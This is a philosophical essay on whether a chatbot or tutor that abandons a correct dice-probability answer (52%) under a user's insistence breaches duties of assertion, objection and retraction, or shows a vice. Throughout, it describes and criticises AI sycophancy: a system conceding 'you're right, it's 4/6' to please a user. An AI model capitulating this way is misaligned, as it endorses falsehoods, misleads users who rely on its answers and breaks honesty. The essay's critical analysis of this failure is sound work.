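Philosophers had human speakers in mind, so applying these duties to a chatbot assumes that a chatbot can make assertions in the first place.

In the dice case, the system breaks none of these duties when it answers 52%, because it can do the calculation. The user then replies "No, it's 4/6", which is a mistake for the system to correct. The number of duties it breaks next depends on how it responds.

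| Reply to "No, it's 4/6" | Has grounds? | Corrects the mistake? | Stands by 52%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's still 52%. Adding counts a run with two sixes twice." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Shall we try two dice next?" | Asserts nothing | No | Unclear |
| "Forget my figure. I'd rather not say." | Asserts no figure | No | No |
| "You may be right, I'm not certain." | Doubtful, since it has no reason for the uncertainty | No | No |
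| "Sorry, you're right, it's 4/6." | No | No | No |

If the system had said 4/6 at the start, it would have broken only the duty to have grounds, because there would not yet have been a mistake to correct or an answer to withdraw.

### Having grounds

Laura Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, reports that many philosophers accept a knowledge norm of assertion, which says that one must assert something only if one knows it. Timothy Williamson defends it. Jennifer Lackey, in *The Duty to Object*, lists several rivals, including norms that require truth, rational credibility or supportive reasons, and her own norm, which requires that the assertion be reasonable to believe. The system's "it's 4/6" is false, and a minute's arithmetic would show that, so it is hard to see how the assertion could satisfy any of these norms.

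The truth norm and the knowledge norm differ on lucky concessions. Suppose the system first answers 4/6, then at once agrees with a user who says 52%. Its new answer is true, which satisfies the truth norm, but it breaks the knowledge norm, because the system hasn't checked the answer and so doesn't know it. This seems to favour the knowledge norm, since the reply is as careless as the one in the original case.

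The knowledge norm allows some backing down. If a user's confident denial gives the system some reason to doubt a fact it only half remembers, it can say it isn't sure, but it can't assert the user's version as fact.

A norm of this kind explains why an assertion is improper, but not whom it wrongs. A stranger who read the conversation later could criticise the system's "4/6" on the same grounds as the user. The assurance view of testimony gives the user a special position. Quill Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, traces this view to 2005 articles by Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman. On this view, a speaker who tells someone something not only gives them evidence but also invites them to rely on the speaker's word and takes responsibility for it.

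The resulting duty is a directed duty, meaning the speaker owes it to a particular person. A breach wrongs that person, who may complain about it or waive the duty in advance. A novelist might waive it by writing, "Agree with whatever I say about the dice, because my character is bad at maths." An ordinary user who says "No, it's 4/6" has disagreed with the system but hasn't given it permission to say false things.

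The speaker also remains responsible for a claim after making it. According to Caponetto, an assertion commits the speaker to having reasons for it. Listeners may ask for those reasons, criticise the speaker if the reasons are weak, and repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. If a friend doubts the 52%, the user should be able to get the calculation from the system.

Matthew Vermaire has challenged the assurance view with an example that Kukla retells. Zane, an environmental scientist, says that pollution from a paint factory killed most of the trout in a die-off. Later the company considers him for a well-paid job, and he takes the claim back. Anyone who knows the story can see why he retracted it, and has as much reason as before to blame the factory. So Zane's assurance seems never to have added anything to the evidence.

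Kukla replies that telling and asserting are different acts. Zane has withdrawn his telling, because he no longer invites anyone to depend on his word. But he hasn't convincingly given up the assertion, and people may still cite him as a source for it. Kukla thinks his withdrawal of the telling succeeds but is ethically impermissible.

This reply doesn't settle whether assurance affects how strongly a listener should believe something, and Kukla doesn't claim that it does. But it helps explain what a user who knows that the system gives way to everyone still loses. The 52% figure is still good evidence for them after the system concedes, so their beliefs needn't be any worse. However, they no longer have a speaker who answers for the figure. The loss is small if the calculation is still on the screen for them to check, and larger if they had to take the answer on trust.

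### Correcting someone else's mistake

Lackey begins with an example in which someone at a departmental gathering claims that a colleague plagiarised part of his book. A listener who knows that this is only a rumour seems obliged to say so. The norms of assertion can't explain why, because they concern what speakers may say rather than what listeners must do in response. The accuser may also satisfy a norm of reasonable belief by having strong but misleading evidence, yet a listener who knows that someone fabricated the evidence should still object. Similarly, a user whose teacher told them to add the probabilities may have some excuse for saying 4/6, but the system should still correct them.

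Lackey uses "objection" to mean an assertion that someone adds to a conversation to correct the record. It needn't be likely to persuade anyone. A system that repeats 52% and explains the double counting has therefore done its duty, even if the user remains unconvinced.

Lackey argues that the duty to object is partly epistemic. This conflicts with the common assumptions that epistemic duties concern only what to believe, not how to act, and that they concern only one's own beliefs. She sees no reason for the second restriction. If true belief is valuable, it is valuable in other people too, and someone obliged to pursue it for themselves should sometimes have to help others get it. She compares making a minor correction to handing a starving person an apple from the kitchen table.

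To separate the epistemic duty from moral ones, Lackey imagines knowing that a data set is inaccurate while a colleague in the social sciences believes it is accurate. Nothing practical or moral is likely to depend on the colleague's belief. Yet if the colleague found out that Lackey had known and kept quiet, their anger or disappointment would seem justified, and it wouldn't help to point out that nothing important was at stake.

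The example is convincing that the duty exists, but less convincing about where it comes from. People usually get angry when they think someone has wronged them, and the colleague may be angry that someone they work with withheld easy help. Lackey has removed the practical consequences of the belief but not the working relationship, so the duty may still be a moral one that concerns knowledge. The user in the dice case has a claim to a correction on either reading, even if they asked out of curiosity.

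The duty can't cover every mistake. Lackey sees false claims every day on billboards, on social media and in conversations with strangers, and correcting them all would take up her life. She rejects the view that she has a duty to correct each one but is usually excused from it, because people don't act as if they had such a duty. If a flood stops someone from keeping a promise to visit a friend in hospital, they will still regret it and apologise, but nobody apologises for failing to correct a stranger's mistake on the train.

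Whether someone must object also depends on what other people do. Suppose a guest at a party says that a place called Farmhouse closes at 11. If another guest says they were there until midnight last night, nobody else has to add anything. If everyone stays silent, each person who knows better is under more pressure to speak. By contrast, if two people have each promised to visit Rose in hospital, a visit from one doesn't release the other from their promise.

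What a speaker owes also depends on their position. Lackey thinks that a paediatrician has a greater duty than the average citizen to speak up about vaccine safety, and that a tenured professor has a greater duty than a junior colleague to object to a sexist remark. People with authority are more likely to be believed and usually risk less by speaking up. She cites an experiment in which Kevin Munger used Twitter bots to reprimand people for racist harassment. The harassers used significantly fewer slurs when the bot appeared to be a white man with many followers.

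Both patterns make sense if each person can make only a limited number of effective objections. People tune out someone who objects to everything, and 35 objections from one colleague carry less weight than one objection from each of 35 colleagues. So people have to choose when to object, much as donors choose which charities to support.

### Does a private conversation leave any choice?

Lackey concludes that the duty to object is an imperfect duty, which means people have latitude about when and how to fulfil it. The duty of charity is also imperfect, so a donor can send $200 a month to Oxfam or $500 twice a year to Habitat for Humanity. The duty to keep a promise doesn't allow this latitude, and someone who has promised to visit Rose on Tuesday can't visit George instead. People can also do more than an imperfect duty requires and deserve praise for it, but they can't keep more promises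 than they have made.

She also thinks the duty to object belongs to groups. If three colleagues hear someone falsely say that the dean is resigning, one of them has to correct it, and that correction fulfills the duty for all three. Each member's share of the duty depends on their knowledge, authority and security, and on what the others do.

But the latitude can disappear. At a conference, a scientist praises a cancer protocol that another researcher has tried for three years and found ineffective and often harmful. The second researcher can't justify keeping quiet by saying that she corrects plenty of mistakes in journals. Lackey calls this an epistemic rescue, by analogy with saving a drowning child, and says that the duty becomes perfect. Special relationships can also remove the latitude. A doctor may choose which discredited treatments to criticise in public, but she must tell her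 own patient if he is relying on one.

A private conversation about a die also removes most of the system's latitude over whether to correct the user. Nobody else is there to do it. The system has the calculation, the user came to it for answers, and a correction takes a sentence or two. It also doesn't face the retaliation that might keep a junior colleague quiet. By Lackey's criteria, correcting the user looks like a perfect duty here.

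Low stakes probably don't remove the duty to offer a correction here. Lackey lists stakes among the things that can affect the duty, and a question about a die is closer to Farmhouse's closing time than to cancer treatment. But low stakes mainly matter when a correction competes with something else worth doing, and it is hard to see what that would be here, since the user asked this very question.

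The system still has some choice of method, and could restate the calculation or ask a question that exposes the mistake. It also has more latitude about mistakes the user didn't ask about. If someone wants help with a party invitation and mentions in passing that four rolls give a 4/6 chance of a six, the system might reasonably leave the mistake uncorrected. Users would probably tune out a chatbot that corrected every slip, as they would a colleague.

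The user has responsibilities too. In *The Duty to Listen*, Joshi and McKenna defend an imperfect duty to listen critically, which includes scrutinising what others say and giving good arguments their due. They think people need to do this to maintain their shared store of knowledge. A user who ignores the calculation and repeats 4/6 isn't listening well. But when the user objects, the system becomes a listener, and accepting the objection without checking it is also poor listening.

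### What can a listener infer from silence?

Lackey's *Silence and Objecting* sets out and criticises Sanford Goldberg's view that people in a conversation are entitled, by default, to take a hearer's silence about a claim as acceptance of it. He argues that conversation is cooperative, and that it would be uncooperative to reject a claim without saying so. On his view, the entitlement is also a normative expectation, so we may hold one another to it. Someone who silently rejects a claim negligently risks misleading others, certainly about their own view and possibly about whether the claim is true.

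Goldberg allows exceptions. The entitlement lapses if the exchange isn't really a conversation, or if something else explains the silence better. Lackey replies that exceptions ought to be unusual, and these aren't. She describes five common reasons for silence besides agreement:

- People save their objections for occasions when others will listen.
- People with little power may find it costly or impossible to object.
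- Some people are shy, and some cultures discourage open disagreement.
- Silence has several functions even within one culture, and can signal dissent as well as assent.
- People are often tired, busy or distracted.

Listeners usually can't tell which of these applies. Lackey therefore doubts that we can generally infer anything from silence, and she thinks Goldberg's view suits an idealised conversation in which everyone is free to cooperate.

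This objection is strong against a general rule about people, but weaker for a chatbot. A chatbot doesn't get tired or have errands to run, and it always replies, so it stays silent on a point by leaving it out of an answer. A user who writes "No, it's 4/6" and gets back "Shall we try two dice next?" could reasonably conclude that the system has accepted the correction. But if training has taught a system to avoid displeasing users, its silence is somewhat like a junior employee's, and the user can infer less from it.

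We can also ask speakers to take care over other people's beliefs without settling what silence means. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* defends a duty to take reasonable care that others don't form or confirm false beliefs on the basis of what we say, do or omit. The word "confirm" matters here because the user in the dice case may have believed 4/6 before asking. The duty would cover both an outright "you're right" and a silence that the user is likely to take as agreement.

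### Taking back a sound answer

A concession also changes the status of what the system said earlier. Retraction is the speech act of withdrawing an earlier assertion, so that the speaker no longer stands behind it. Caponetto describes it as ending the normative effects of the earlier speech act from then on. The system still said 52%, but after a successful retraction, the user is no longer entitled to ask it to defend that figure.

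Egan (2023), in *Norms and Effects for Assertion and Retraction*, asks whether retraction is a distinct speech act or something we do by other means, such as apologising or asserting the opposite. "Sorry, you're right, it's 4/6" counts as retracting 52% on either answer, because it contains an apology and a claim incompatible with 52%. The distinction matters more for "Forget my figure", which retracts without denying anything. Kukla points out that people can retract claims they still believe, perhaps because they don't want to be on record as making them.

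According to Kukla, Vermaire and Erik Krabbe both hold that speakers can take back an assertion whenever they like, without explanation. Kukla disagrees, partly because a retraction has to convince its audience, and partly because a retraction that succeeds may still be wrong. An employer who withdraws a job offer because someone more likeable has come along may succeed in retracting it, but has still wronged a candidate who made expensive plans around the offer.

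Kukla also argues that retraction must be neither too hard nor too easy. Speakers need to be able to take things back to respond properly to evidence that they were wrong, but if they could take things back at will, nobody could rely on what anyone had said earlier in the conversation. Capitulation makes retraction too easy. Banning retraction would do harm, though, because the system should withdraw a wrong answer when the user shows why it is wrong.

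*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers a way to measure both sides of this. It counts a model as retracting when it immediately acknowledges that its own answer was wrong or didn't meet the user's requirements, and it uses two scores:

retraction recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

retraction precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

A test that measured only recall, the share of wrong answers a system retracts, would reward capitulation. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user objects to every one. If the system retracts everything, its recall is 100%, but its precision, the share of its retractions that were warranted, is only 20%. If it retracts 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones, both scores are 75%.

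Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, model the opposite failure, in which a speaker lets a false answer stand. A legal assistant sincerely tells a client that they have 30 days to appeal, then learns that the limit is 15. A rule against dishonest statements doesn't oblige the assistant to speak up, because the assistant believed the statement when making it. Icard and colleagues therefore add a duty of persistent honesty, which forbids letting a listener go on believing what the speaker no longer believes. This duty requires a retraction even after the client has missed the deadline, whereas their version of consequentialism requires one only while it can still prevent harm.

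In this model, it is dishonest to deny something one still believes, so a tutor who thinks the answer is 52% and tells the pupil that it isn't breaks even the simpler rule. But if the pupil's confidence has convinced the tutor that the answer is 4/6, persistent honesty requires him to retract 52%. Icard and colleagues take the speaker's later beliefs as given and leave how those beliefs arise to future work. For capitulation, how they arise matters most, so the duty to stand by an answer has to include checking it before withdrawing it, which for the tutor means doing the calculation again.

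Persistent honesty also applies after a concession. Suppose the user then asks about ten rolls, and the system correctly calculates 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. The same method gives 52% for four rolls, so the system can now recognise that its concession was a mistake, and it owes the user a correction. If the user has already lost money on a bet, taking back the 4/6 won't be enough. Kukla thinks that when bad advice has done harm, the adviser should apologise, take responsibility and help to repair the damage.

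### Does capitulation break a stricter duty than silence?

Capitulation is arguably worse than silence, because a silent speaker fails to remove a falsehood, while a capitulating speaker withdraws a truth and endorses the falsehood. The duty to object is imperfect, meaning that speakers have some latitude in when to fulfil it, but they have no latitude in the duty not to withdraw a truth or endorse a falsehood.

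We can test this using Lackey's features of the duty to object. If the dice conversation took place in a group chat and another member immediately posted the correct calculation, the system could say nothing without failing anyone, but it still shouldn't write, "No, 4/6 is right." Status has a similar effect. We would more easily excuse a nervous trainee for keeping quiet when the head of department says 4/6 in a meeting than for announcing that the calculation supports 4/6.

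The argument therefore seems right about endorsing a falsehood. Speakers have some choice about when to object because nobody has time to correct every mistake. But avoiding false endorsements takes no time, and a speaker can avoid them with everyone at once by saying nothing.

A speaker's duty to stand by a true answer allows more exceptions than the duty not to endorse a falsehood, because speakers sometimes have good reasons to stop vouching for something they still believe. A doctor at a party might say that a mole looks harmless and then add, "But don't rely on me, get it examined." Withdrawing her assurance helps the listener because she doesn't suggest that her first impression was wrong.

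How much a speaker wrongs someone by withdrawing an answer also depends on how far that person has relied on it. In the dice case, the user rejected 52% as soon as they heard it. They declined the invitation to rely on the speaker's word, so it is unclear how much the speaker wrongs them by withdrawing it. The duty is stronger towards a user who accepted 52%, worked out a set of bets from it and came back the next day to ask, "Are you sure?"

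The user who objects at once still relies on the system to consider the objection, and will probably assume that it agrees because it has done so. The main wrong in the original dice case is therefore the unfounded "you're right, it's 4/6", and the loss of an answer that the user hadn't yet accepted is secondary.

None of this makes silence acceptable in a private conversation. If the duty to correct is perfect there, a silent system also breaks a perfect duty. It then differs from a system that concedes only in how many duties it breaks and how much it misleads the user. In the earlier example of the adviser, a user who took the concession as a considered verdict ended up confident of 4/6. Silence gives the user less reason to abandon the first answer, unless they read it as acceptance, as Goldberg describes. Lackey's criticism of Goldberg sharpens the contrast, because an explicit concession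 is much less ambiguous than silence.

### Is a concession only good manners?

People often say "you're right" to be polite. A guest who tells the host that the soup doesn't need salt may not mean it, and the host may not take it as testimony about the soup. If a chatbot's "Sorry, you're right, it's 4/6" were understood by both sides as politeness, the chatbot wouldn't be inviting the user to believe it, and nobody would be misled.

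Caponetto's account shows why this wouldn't excuse everything. She discusses a tech mogul who says that women don't make good programmers, takes it back under pressure, adds "I was wrong to generalize the way I did", and goes on hiring only men. In an earlier paper, Kukla and Dan Steinberg argued that this behaviour makes the retraction fail. Caponetto thinks the retraction works, because a reporter who later demanded evidence for the original claim would be out of line. In her view, the insincere part is his explanation that he was wrong to generalize.

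If Caponetto is right, the same can happen with a polite concession. The system may have stopped standing behind 52% even if its "you're right" is insincere and everyone knows it. The user then has no false belief, but also no answer that anyone will defend. On Kukla and Steinberg's view, what the system does next would matter. If it still uses 52% to price the user's bets, it hasn't really taken the figure back.

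But users probably don't hear these concessions as politeness. "It's 4/6" is a specific answer to a request for a number, and the system would use much the same words after a good argument, so the user has no obvious way to tell a polite concession from a justified one. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described sycophantic replies as objective or fair. A system can also be polite without giving up the right answer.

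The user can at least refuse the concession. In *Nevermind* (2024), Lwenn Bussière-Caraes and colleagues treat retractions as proposals to update the conversation, which other participants can reject. A user could reply, "Don't back down, show me why you said 52%." This would work best for users who already suspect the system is only being polite. A user who has just insisted on 4/6 has little reason to reject the system's proposal to drop 52%.

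## Is giving way without reason a vice, a breach of duty, or both?

When a human tutor habitually gives way without reason, it is usually both a vice and a breach of duty. The habit is a bad trait, and when it shows in a lesson, the tutor also fails a pupil who came for the right answer. But either fault can occur without the other, since a good tutor can fail a pupil once, and someone with the habit can give way when nobody is relying on them. The difference is easier to see in people than in AI systems, because tutors clearly have characters and obligations.

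### How to tell a vice from a breach

A vice is a standing disposition, which a person has even when not acting on it, while a breach of duty is something a person does at a particular time. A tutor who says 52%, hears "No, it's 4/6" and replies "Sorry, you're right" has breached a duty, even if he doesn't usually give way like this.

A breach of a directed duty also has a victim. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, separates doing wrong from wronging someone. If someone lies in reply to an unjustly intrusive question, Thompson thinks the liar should be ashamed but hasn't wronged the questioner, who is "the occasion, not the victim" of the lie. Similarly, a tutor who says "Fine, 4/6" to get rid of a stranger in a pub who only wants an argument may have let himself down, but it is hard to see how he has wronged the stranger. It is easier to see how he would wrong a pupil who wanted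 to know the answer.

In *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, Jonker (2020) gives good reasons to doubt that only the pupil may complain. Suppose he has promised to help Stephanie move house but, while having coffee with you, decides not to go. You can criticise him for everything that she can. On his account, Stephanie's special position shows afterwards, when she is the proper person to receive his apology and any redress, and has the power to forgive him. A pupil's mother can likewise criticise the tutor, but she can't accept his apology on her daughter's behalf.

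The remedies therefore differ. After a breach, the tutor should tell the pupil that the answer was 52% all along, apologise, and perhaps compensate the pupil for a lost bet. This doesn't remove the disposition to give way, since a tutor could apologise sincerely every week and still give way at the next lesson. A tutor with the vice needs to change that disposition, for example by learning to redo the calculation before answering an objection, though this won't help a pupil who left last month with the wrong number.

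A vice also differs from a breach of duty because only a duty can be waived. If a pupil tells her tutor not to bother correcting her, he no longer owes her correction, but he can still be a coward for giving way.

### Five tutors

These tests give different verdicts on five tutors who go along with a pupil.

| Case | Vice? | Breach? | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable tutor gives way once | No | Yes | Correction and apology |
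| A habitual capitulator has a pupil who is never fooled | Yes | Yes, but a lesser one | Reform, with little to correct |
| A habitual capitulator has a pupil who happens to be right | Yes | Probably | Reform, and an admission that he didn't check |
| A pupil asks only for encouragement | No | No, unless the tutor endorses 4/6 | Nothing |
| A tutor comes to believe 4/6 | Only if this is a habit | Yes, unless he had a good reason | Correction, and usually an apology |

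A reliable tutor has stood by her correct answers for ten years, but late one Friday, with a headache, she gives way about the die. A single lapse isn't a trait, so she has no vice. She has still wronged the pupil, and her good record may make the wrong worse, because he has good reason to take her "you're right" as a considered judgement. It will therefore mislead him more than the same words from a tutor known to give way easily.

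Suppose a pupil has noticed that her tutor always backs down, so she writes down his first answer and ignores the rest. The tutor has the vice, since he misleads less alert pupils. It is less clear that he wrongs her, because she isn't fooled and goes home with his first answer, 52%.

In an example from *Lying, Deception and Kant*, someone fleeing a murderer lays a false trail of footprints. The murderer follows it because footprints usually lead to people, not because he trusts his victim, so he has no right to feel betrayed. Asserting something is different because it invites trust. The alert pupil now treats her tutor's concessions as evidence about his habits, much as the murderer treats footprints. This may suggest that the tutor can't betray her either.

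But the tutor did invite the pupil's trust, so the tutor still breaches a duty to her even though she has learned not to give that trust, and there is less to repair. People can adjust to someone's failures without releasing them from the duty. If a friend keeps promising to visit and never comes, you eventually stop cooking for him, but he still wrongs you when he fails to turn up. The pupil has also lost the second check that a better tutor would have made.

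In this case, the pupil happens to be right. The tutor first says 4/6, the pupil says "No, it's 52%," and the tutor agrees at once. Strictly, this isn't capitulation, because the tutor's first answer was wrong. But he gave way for his usual reason, so he showed the same vice.

The tutor's final answer is true, but he didn't check it, and whether that breaks a duty depends on what the pupil came for. If a building inspector approves a house without getting out of the car, the buyer can ask for the fee back even if the house turns out to be sound, because the buyer paid for an inspection and didn't get one. The pupil similarly wanted someone to check her answer. The tutor should tell her that he didn't, so that she can ask someone else if it matters.

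The night before an exam, a nervous pupil tells his tutor, "Please don't correct anything tonight, just tell me I'll be all right." He then says that four rolls of a die give a 4/6 chance of a six. The tutor lets the mistake pass and tells him, truthfully, that he has worked hard and is well prepared. She shows no vice and breaches no duty, because he has released her from correcting him that evening.

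The verdict changes if she says, "Yes, 4/6, you've got it." He asked her not to correct his mistakes, but he didn't ask her to confirm them, and he may write 4/6 in the exam the next morning.

Suppose a tutor gives a sound answer, but his pupil disputes it so confidently that the tutor decides he must have misremembered the method. His sincerity doesn't excuse him from the duty to check the answer before withdrawing it. If he is often talked out of sound answers this way, he also has a vice.

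The case would be different if the pupil had shown him a computer simulation of 10,000 sets of four rolls, with a six in 67% of them, and neither of them could reasonably have spotted the bug. The tutor would have had real evidence for the wrong answer, and he would have been warranted in lowering his confidence in 52%. If he later found the bug, he would owe the pupil a correction but have little to apologise for.

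### Can a pupil agree to empty agreement?

The pupil who wanted encouragement waived a duty in one sentence. Other waivers are more doubtful, because the wrong person gives them, they cover less than the tutor assumes, or the person giving them doesn't know what they are giving up.

Suppose the pupil's parents pay for the lessons and ask the tutor to agree with their son, because he gets upset when he is wrong. Whether they can waive the duty depends on whom the tutor owes it to. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, calls this the direction problem and discusses theories that answer it by appeal to control, demands or interests. The parents control the lessons and could cancel them. But the boy asks the question and will believe the answer, so the duty mainly protects his interests. The parents can probably tell the tutor not to teach probability at all, but I doubt they can permit the tutor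 to tell their son that he is right about the die.

Control and protection can also belong to different people. Jonker gives the example of a rule against searching a home without a judge's consent. The judge can permit the search, but the rule protects the resident. Similarly, we may let parents decide what their small child hears about a grandparent's illness, but they hold that power for the child's sake.

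The pupil can't waive other people's claims either. Suppose he has promised to bring his study group the right answer, but asks the tutor to agree with whatever he says. Jonker mentions a duty not to interfere with someone's ability to keep a promise, which the person who promised can't waive without wronging the person he promised. If the tutor knows about the study group, the pupil's permission isn't enough to make it right for the tutor to agree with whatever he says.

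Even a valid waiver may cover only one evening or one topic, and the person can take it back. If the pupil who wanted encouragement asks, "But seriously, is it 4/6?", he wants an answer again, and the tutor should give him the right one.

The hardest question is whether preferring agreeable answers amounts to consenting to them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated supportive replies more highly and were more willing to return. Whether that preference counts as consent depends on what people think the agreement means. If a tutor's pupils choose him because they think his agreement shows they are right, they haven't consented to his agreeing with them regardless.

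Suppose a pupil gets 60 of 100 practice questions right and shows all her answers to two tutors. The agreeable tutor endorses all 60 right answers and 35 of the wrong ones. The careful tutor endorses 55 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones.

| | Answers endorsed | Endorsed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable tutor | 95 | 60, or about 63% |
| Careful tutor | 60 | 55, or about 92% |

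The pupil enjoys her lessons with the agreeable tutor more because he keeps telling her that she is right. But an answer he endorses is barely more likely to be right than the 60% she would have had by trusting herself. If she thinks his endorsement means what the careful tutor's does, she prefers him for something he doesn't provide, and her preference doesn't show that she has agreed to go without it.

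In *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson asks what exactly people have to consent to. A student who picks up a book in a library consents to reading it, though nobody asked the student whether the author should write it. The pupil would have to consent to the tutor agreeing with her whatever she said. Wanting agreement doesn't show that she consents to this. Neither does vaguely suspecting that the tutor is soft, just as suspecting that a restaurant overcharges doesn't mean agreeing to be overcharged. A user who has read a general warning that chatbots can be sycophantic seems to be in the same position.

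If the pupil does know that the agreement is empty, her consent can be valid, but she can no longer learn anything from the agreement. If she wanted confirmation, it has lost its main appeal. She may still find it comforting, as people enjoy compliments they don't quite believe, and a tutor who plays along doesn't wrong her.

There is at least one way around this. In September, an anxious pupil tells his tutor, "The night before the exam, tell me I'm right whatever I say. I'll have forgotten asking by then." He knows what he is consenting to, and the tutor's agreement can still fool him later. This seems to be a valid waiver, much like consent to a trial in which some patients will get a placebo, although it would be sensible to check that he still wants it. Such a request is very unusual, and nobody should infer it from a pupil looking pleased.

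People may be unable to waive some duties owed to them, even with full information. Jonker argues that we owe it to people not to enslave them even if they consent, partly because those in danger of enslavement may consent under duress and misinformation, and partly because a power to consent would undermine their autonomy without serving their other interests. Letting a novelist ask for false answers about a die has no such serious consequences, but the argument becomes more plausible if a frightened patient asks a doctor to agree that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe. The patient can perhaps decline to hear about the risks, but it is much less clear that they can authorise the doctor to deny them.

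### Is it paternalistic to stand firm?

A pupil who wants to hear 4/6 might complain that a tutor who won't say it is treating her like a child. Jackson's most developed definition of epistemic paternalism is intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Repeating 52% to a pupil who asked for the odds hardly fits this definition, because the answer is part of the help she wanted with her inquiry. The tutor also needn't be acting for her good, since he may refuse to say 4/6 just because he doesn't believe it.

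But a correction can be paternalistic if the person has asked not to hear it. Jackson's examples include telling people how a film ends when they don't want to know, and giving patients a diagnosis they have chosen not to learn. Correcting the nervous pupil on the night before the exam would be mildly paternalistic, which is another reason to take his waiver seriously.

Arguments can also be unwelcome. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of their ability to weigh those reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on their sphere of agency. A tutor might do this by slowly explaining the double counting for a fifth time after the pupil has said she understands the argument and wants to move on.

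*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that rational persuasion can be wrong, but says this is because it goes against the person's will. On this view, a tutor who keeps arguing because he loves probability can wrong his pupil by ignoring what she wants, even if he has complete confidence in her. Bondy (2024) replies to Tsai and argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic.

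None of this gives the tutor a reason to say 4/6. He can say, "I still get 52%, but we can leave it there." That keeps the answer available, ends the lecture and lets the pupil disagree. A person can stand by an answer without defending it until the other person gives up.

Capitulation is often the more paternalistic choice. Suppose the tutor says "you're right" because he thinks the pupil is too fragile for a correction. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017) develops a family of views on which paternalists go wrong by replacing a person's judgement about her own ends, or how to pursue them, with their own supposedly better judgement. The tutor has decided for the pupil that comfort matters more to her than the right number, and she can't object because she doesn't know he has done so. By Jackson's definition, this is ordinary rather than epistemic paternalism, since he isn't trying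 to improve her beliefs.

The tutor's false concession could become epistemic paternalism if he thought that correcting the student would make her drop the course and learn less overall. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that people are sometimes justified in interfering with someone's inquiry without consent for that person's epistemic good. Perhaps some false concessions would qualify, but they must be rare, because "Let's look at this one again on Monday" would usually keep her on the course without misleading her. Even if the concession was justified, the tutor should explain it to her on Monday. Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong with Lying?*, describes the common view that people who tell a justified lie still feel guilty towards the person they deceived, and may want to apologise once the need for deception is over.

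### Is the vice or the duty more basic?

If capitulation is usually both a vice and a breach, one might explain the other. A virtue ethicist could explain the breach by the vice, saying that the tutor's reply is wrong because a good tutor wouldn't give it. On a common version of virtue ethics, an act is right if and only if a fully virtuous person would characteristically do it in the same circumstances.

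In *Virtues for the Imperfect*, Nieswandt and Hlobil discuss an objection to this from the philosopher Robert Johnson, that some right acts are only available to people with faults. For example, a tutor who knows that he gives way too easily might tell his pupils to make him show his working whenever he backs down. A fully virtuous tutor has no such habit and would never need to say this, but it is surely right for the weaker tutor to say it. The same is true of admitting to a pupil, "I gave in to you yesterday, and I shouldn't have."

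Tiberius gives a good reply in *How to Think About Virtue and Right* by defining right action by a virtuous person's reasons, not by what that person would do. A virtuous tutor cares whether pupils end up with the truth, and this gives the weaker tutor a reason to warn his pupils and apologise. *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* offers other replies, one of which counts an act as wrong if and only if a vicious person would do it. This works less well here because a habitual capitulator would also agree with a pupil who had a good argument against 4/6, and agreeing with that pupil is right.

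Even with Tiberius's repair, though, the theory has trouble explaining why the tutor should apologise to the pupil in particular, which seems to me the strongest objection to it. Thompson reports a parallel criticism of John Rawls's theory of promises. On that theory, everyone in the practice of promising is equally well placed to accuse someone of breaking a promise, which leaves out the special position of the person who received it. Similarly, the pupil, her mother and the head teacher can all say that a good tutor wouldn't have given way, but this doesn't explain why only the pupil can forgive him. *Virtue Ethics and Social Morality* (2014) discusses a related complaint, that virtue ethics answers questions about what we ought to do in too self-focused a way.

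A virtue ethicist can reply that justice is also a virtue, and that a just tutor thinks about what he owes his pupils. But then he must already owe them something before he can think about it. Some philosophers accept this and add a duty-based account of justice to a broader theory of virtue. Cokelet calls this grafting and gives Mark LeBar's recent work as an example. This approach is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the vice explains the duty.

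Alternatively, the duty might be basic, and calling the tutor vicious might only be a prediction that he will break it again. This view explains the apology well, but it doesn't easily explain faults that wrong nobody. Imagine a retired tutor who works out the dice problem for his own interest and gets 52%. He then reads an anonymous online comment that says only "it's 4/6", and he crosses out his answer. Nobody was relying on him and he tells nobody, so he hasn't broken a duty to anyone else, yet he has the same failing that misled his pupils for years.

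The duty also seems to depend partly on virtue. A tutor should check an answer before withdrawing it, but no rule settles in advance how carefully. A minute is enough for the die, while a disputed date in history might take an afternoon in a library. To decide how much checking is enough, we would probably ask what a conscientious tutor would do.

On a compromise view, the vice is real, but it is a disposition to break the duty. This would explain why the two so often occur together. But this definition is too broad. A spiteful tutor who swaps right answers for wrong ones and a forgetful tutor who loses track of what he said are both disposed to break the duty, but neither is a capitulator. We could narrow the definition to a disposition to break the duty *because someone objects*. That describes a working tutor who capitulates, but it excludes a retired tutor who is just as disposed to give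 way but no longer has students to whom he owes the duty.

It seems better to define the vice without mentioning the duty, as a disposition to give up well-supported answers when people object without giving reasons. The duty comes from the pupil's reliance on the tutor. Acting on the disposition breaks the duty when someone is relying on the speaker and hasn't waived their claim to a sound answer. Neither the vice nor the duty has to be derived from the other, and this account fits all five verdicts in the table as well as the case of the retired tutor.

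### What the speaker does to their own thinking

The retired tutor damages only his own inquiry. A working tutor may also damage his own if he keeps reasoning from what he conceded. Suppose he agrees to 4/6, and the pupil then asks for the chance that two separate sets of four rolls both contain a six. The right answer is about 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%, but starting from 4/6 he gets 4/9, or 44%. His 4/6 was too high by a bit more than a quarter, and 4/9 is too high by about two-thirds.

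If the tutor believes these figures, his own knowledge suffers as well as the pupil's. This part of the fault is self-regarding, and gullibility or underconfidence describes it well. If he is only playing along, he still knows that the answer is 27%, and his beliefs stay accurate as long as he doesn't confuse the two sets of figures. The self-regarding part is then closer to the shame that Thompson associates with lying, which a person can deserve without wronging anyone.

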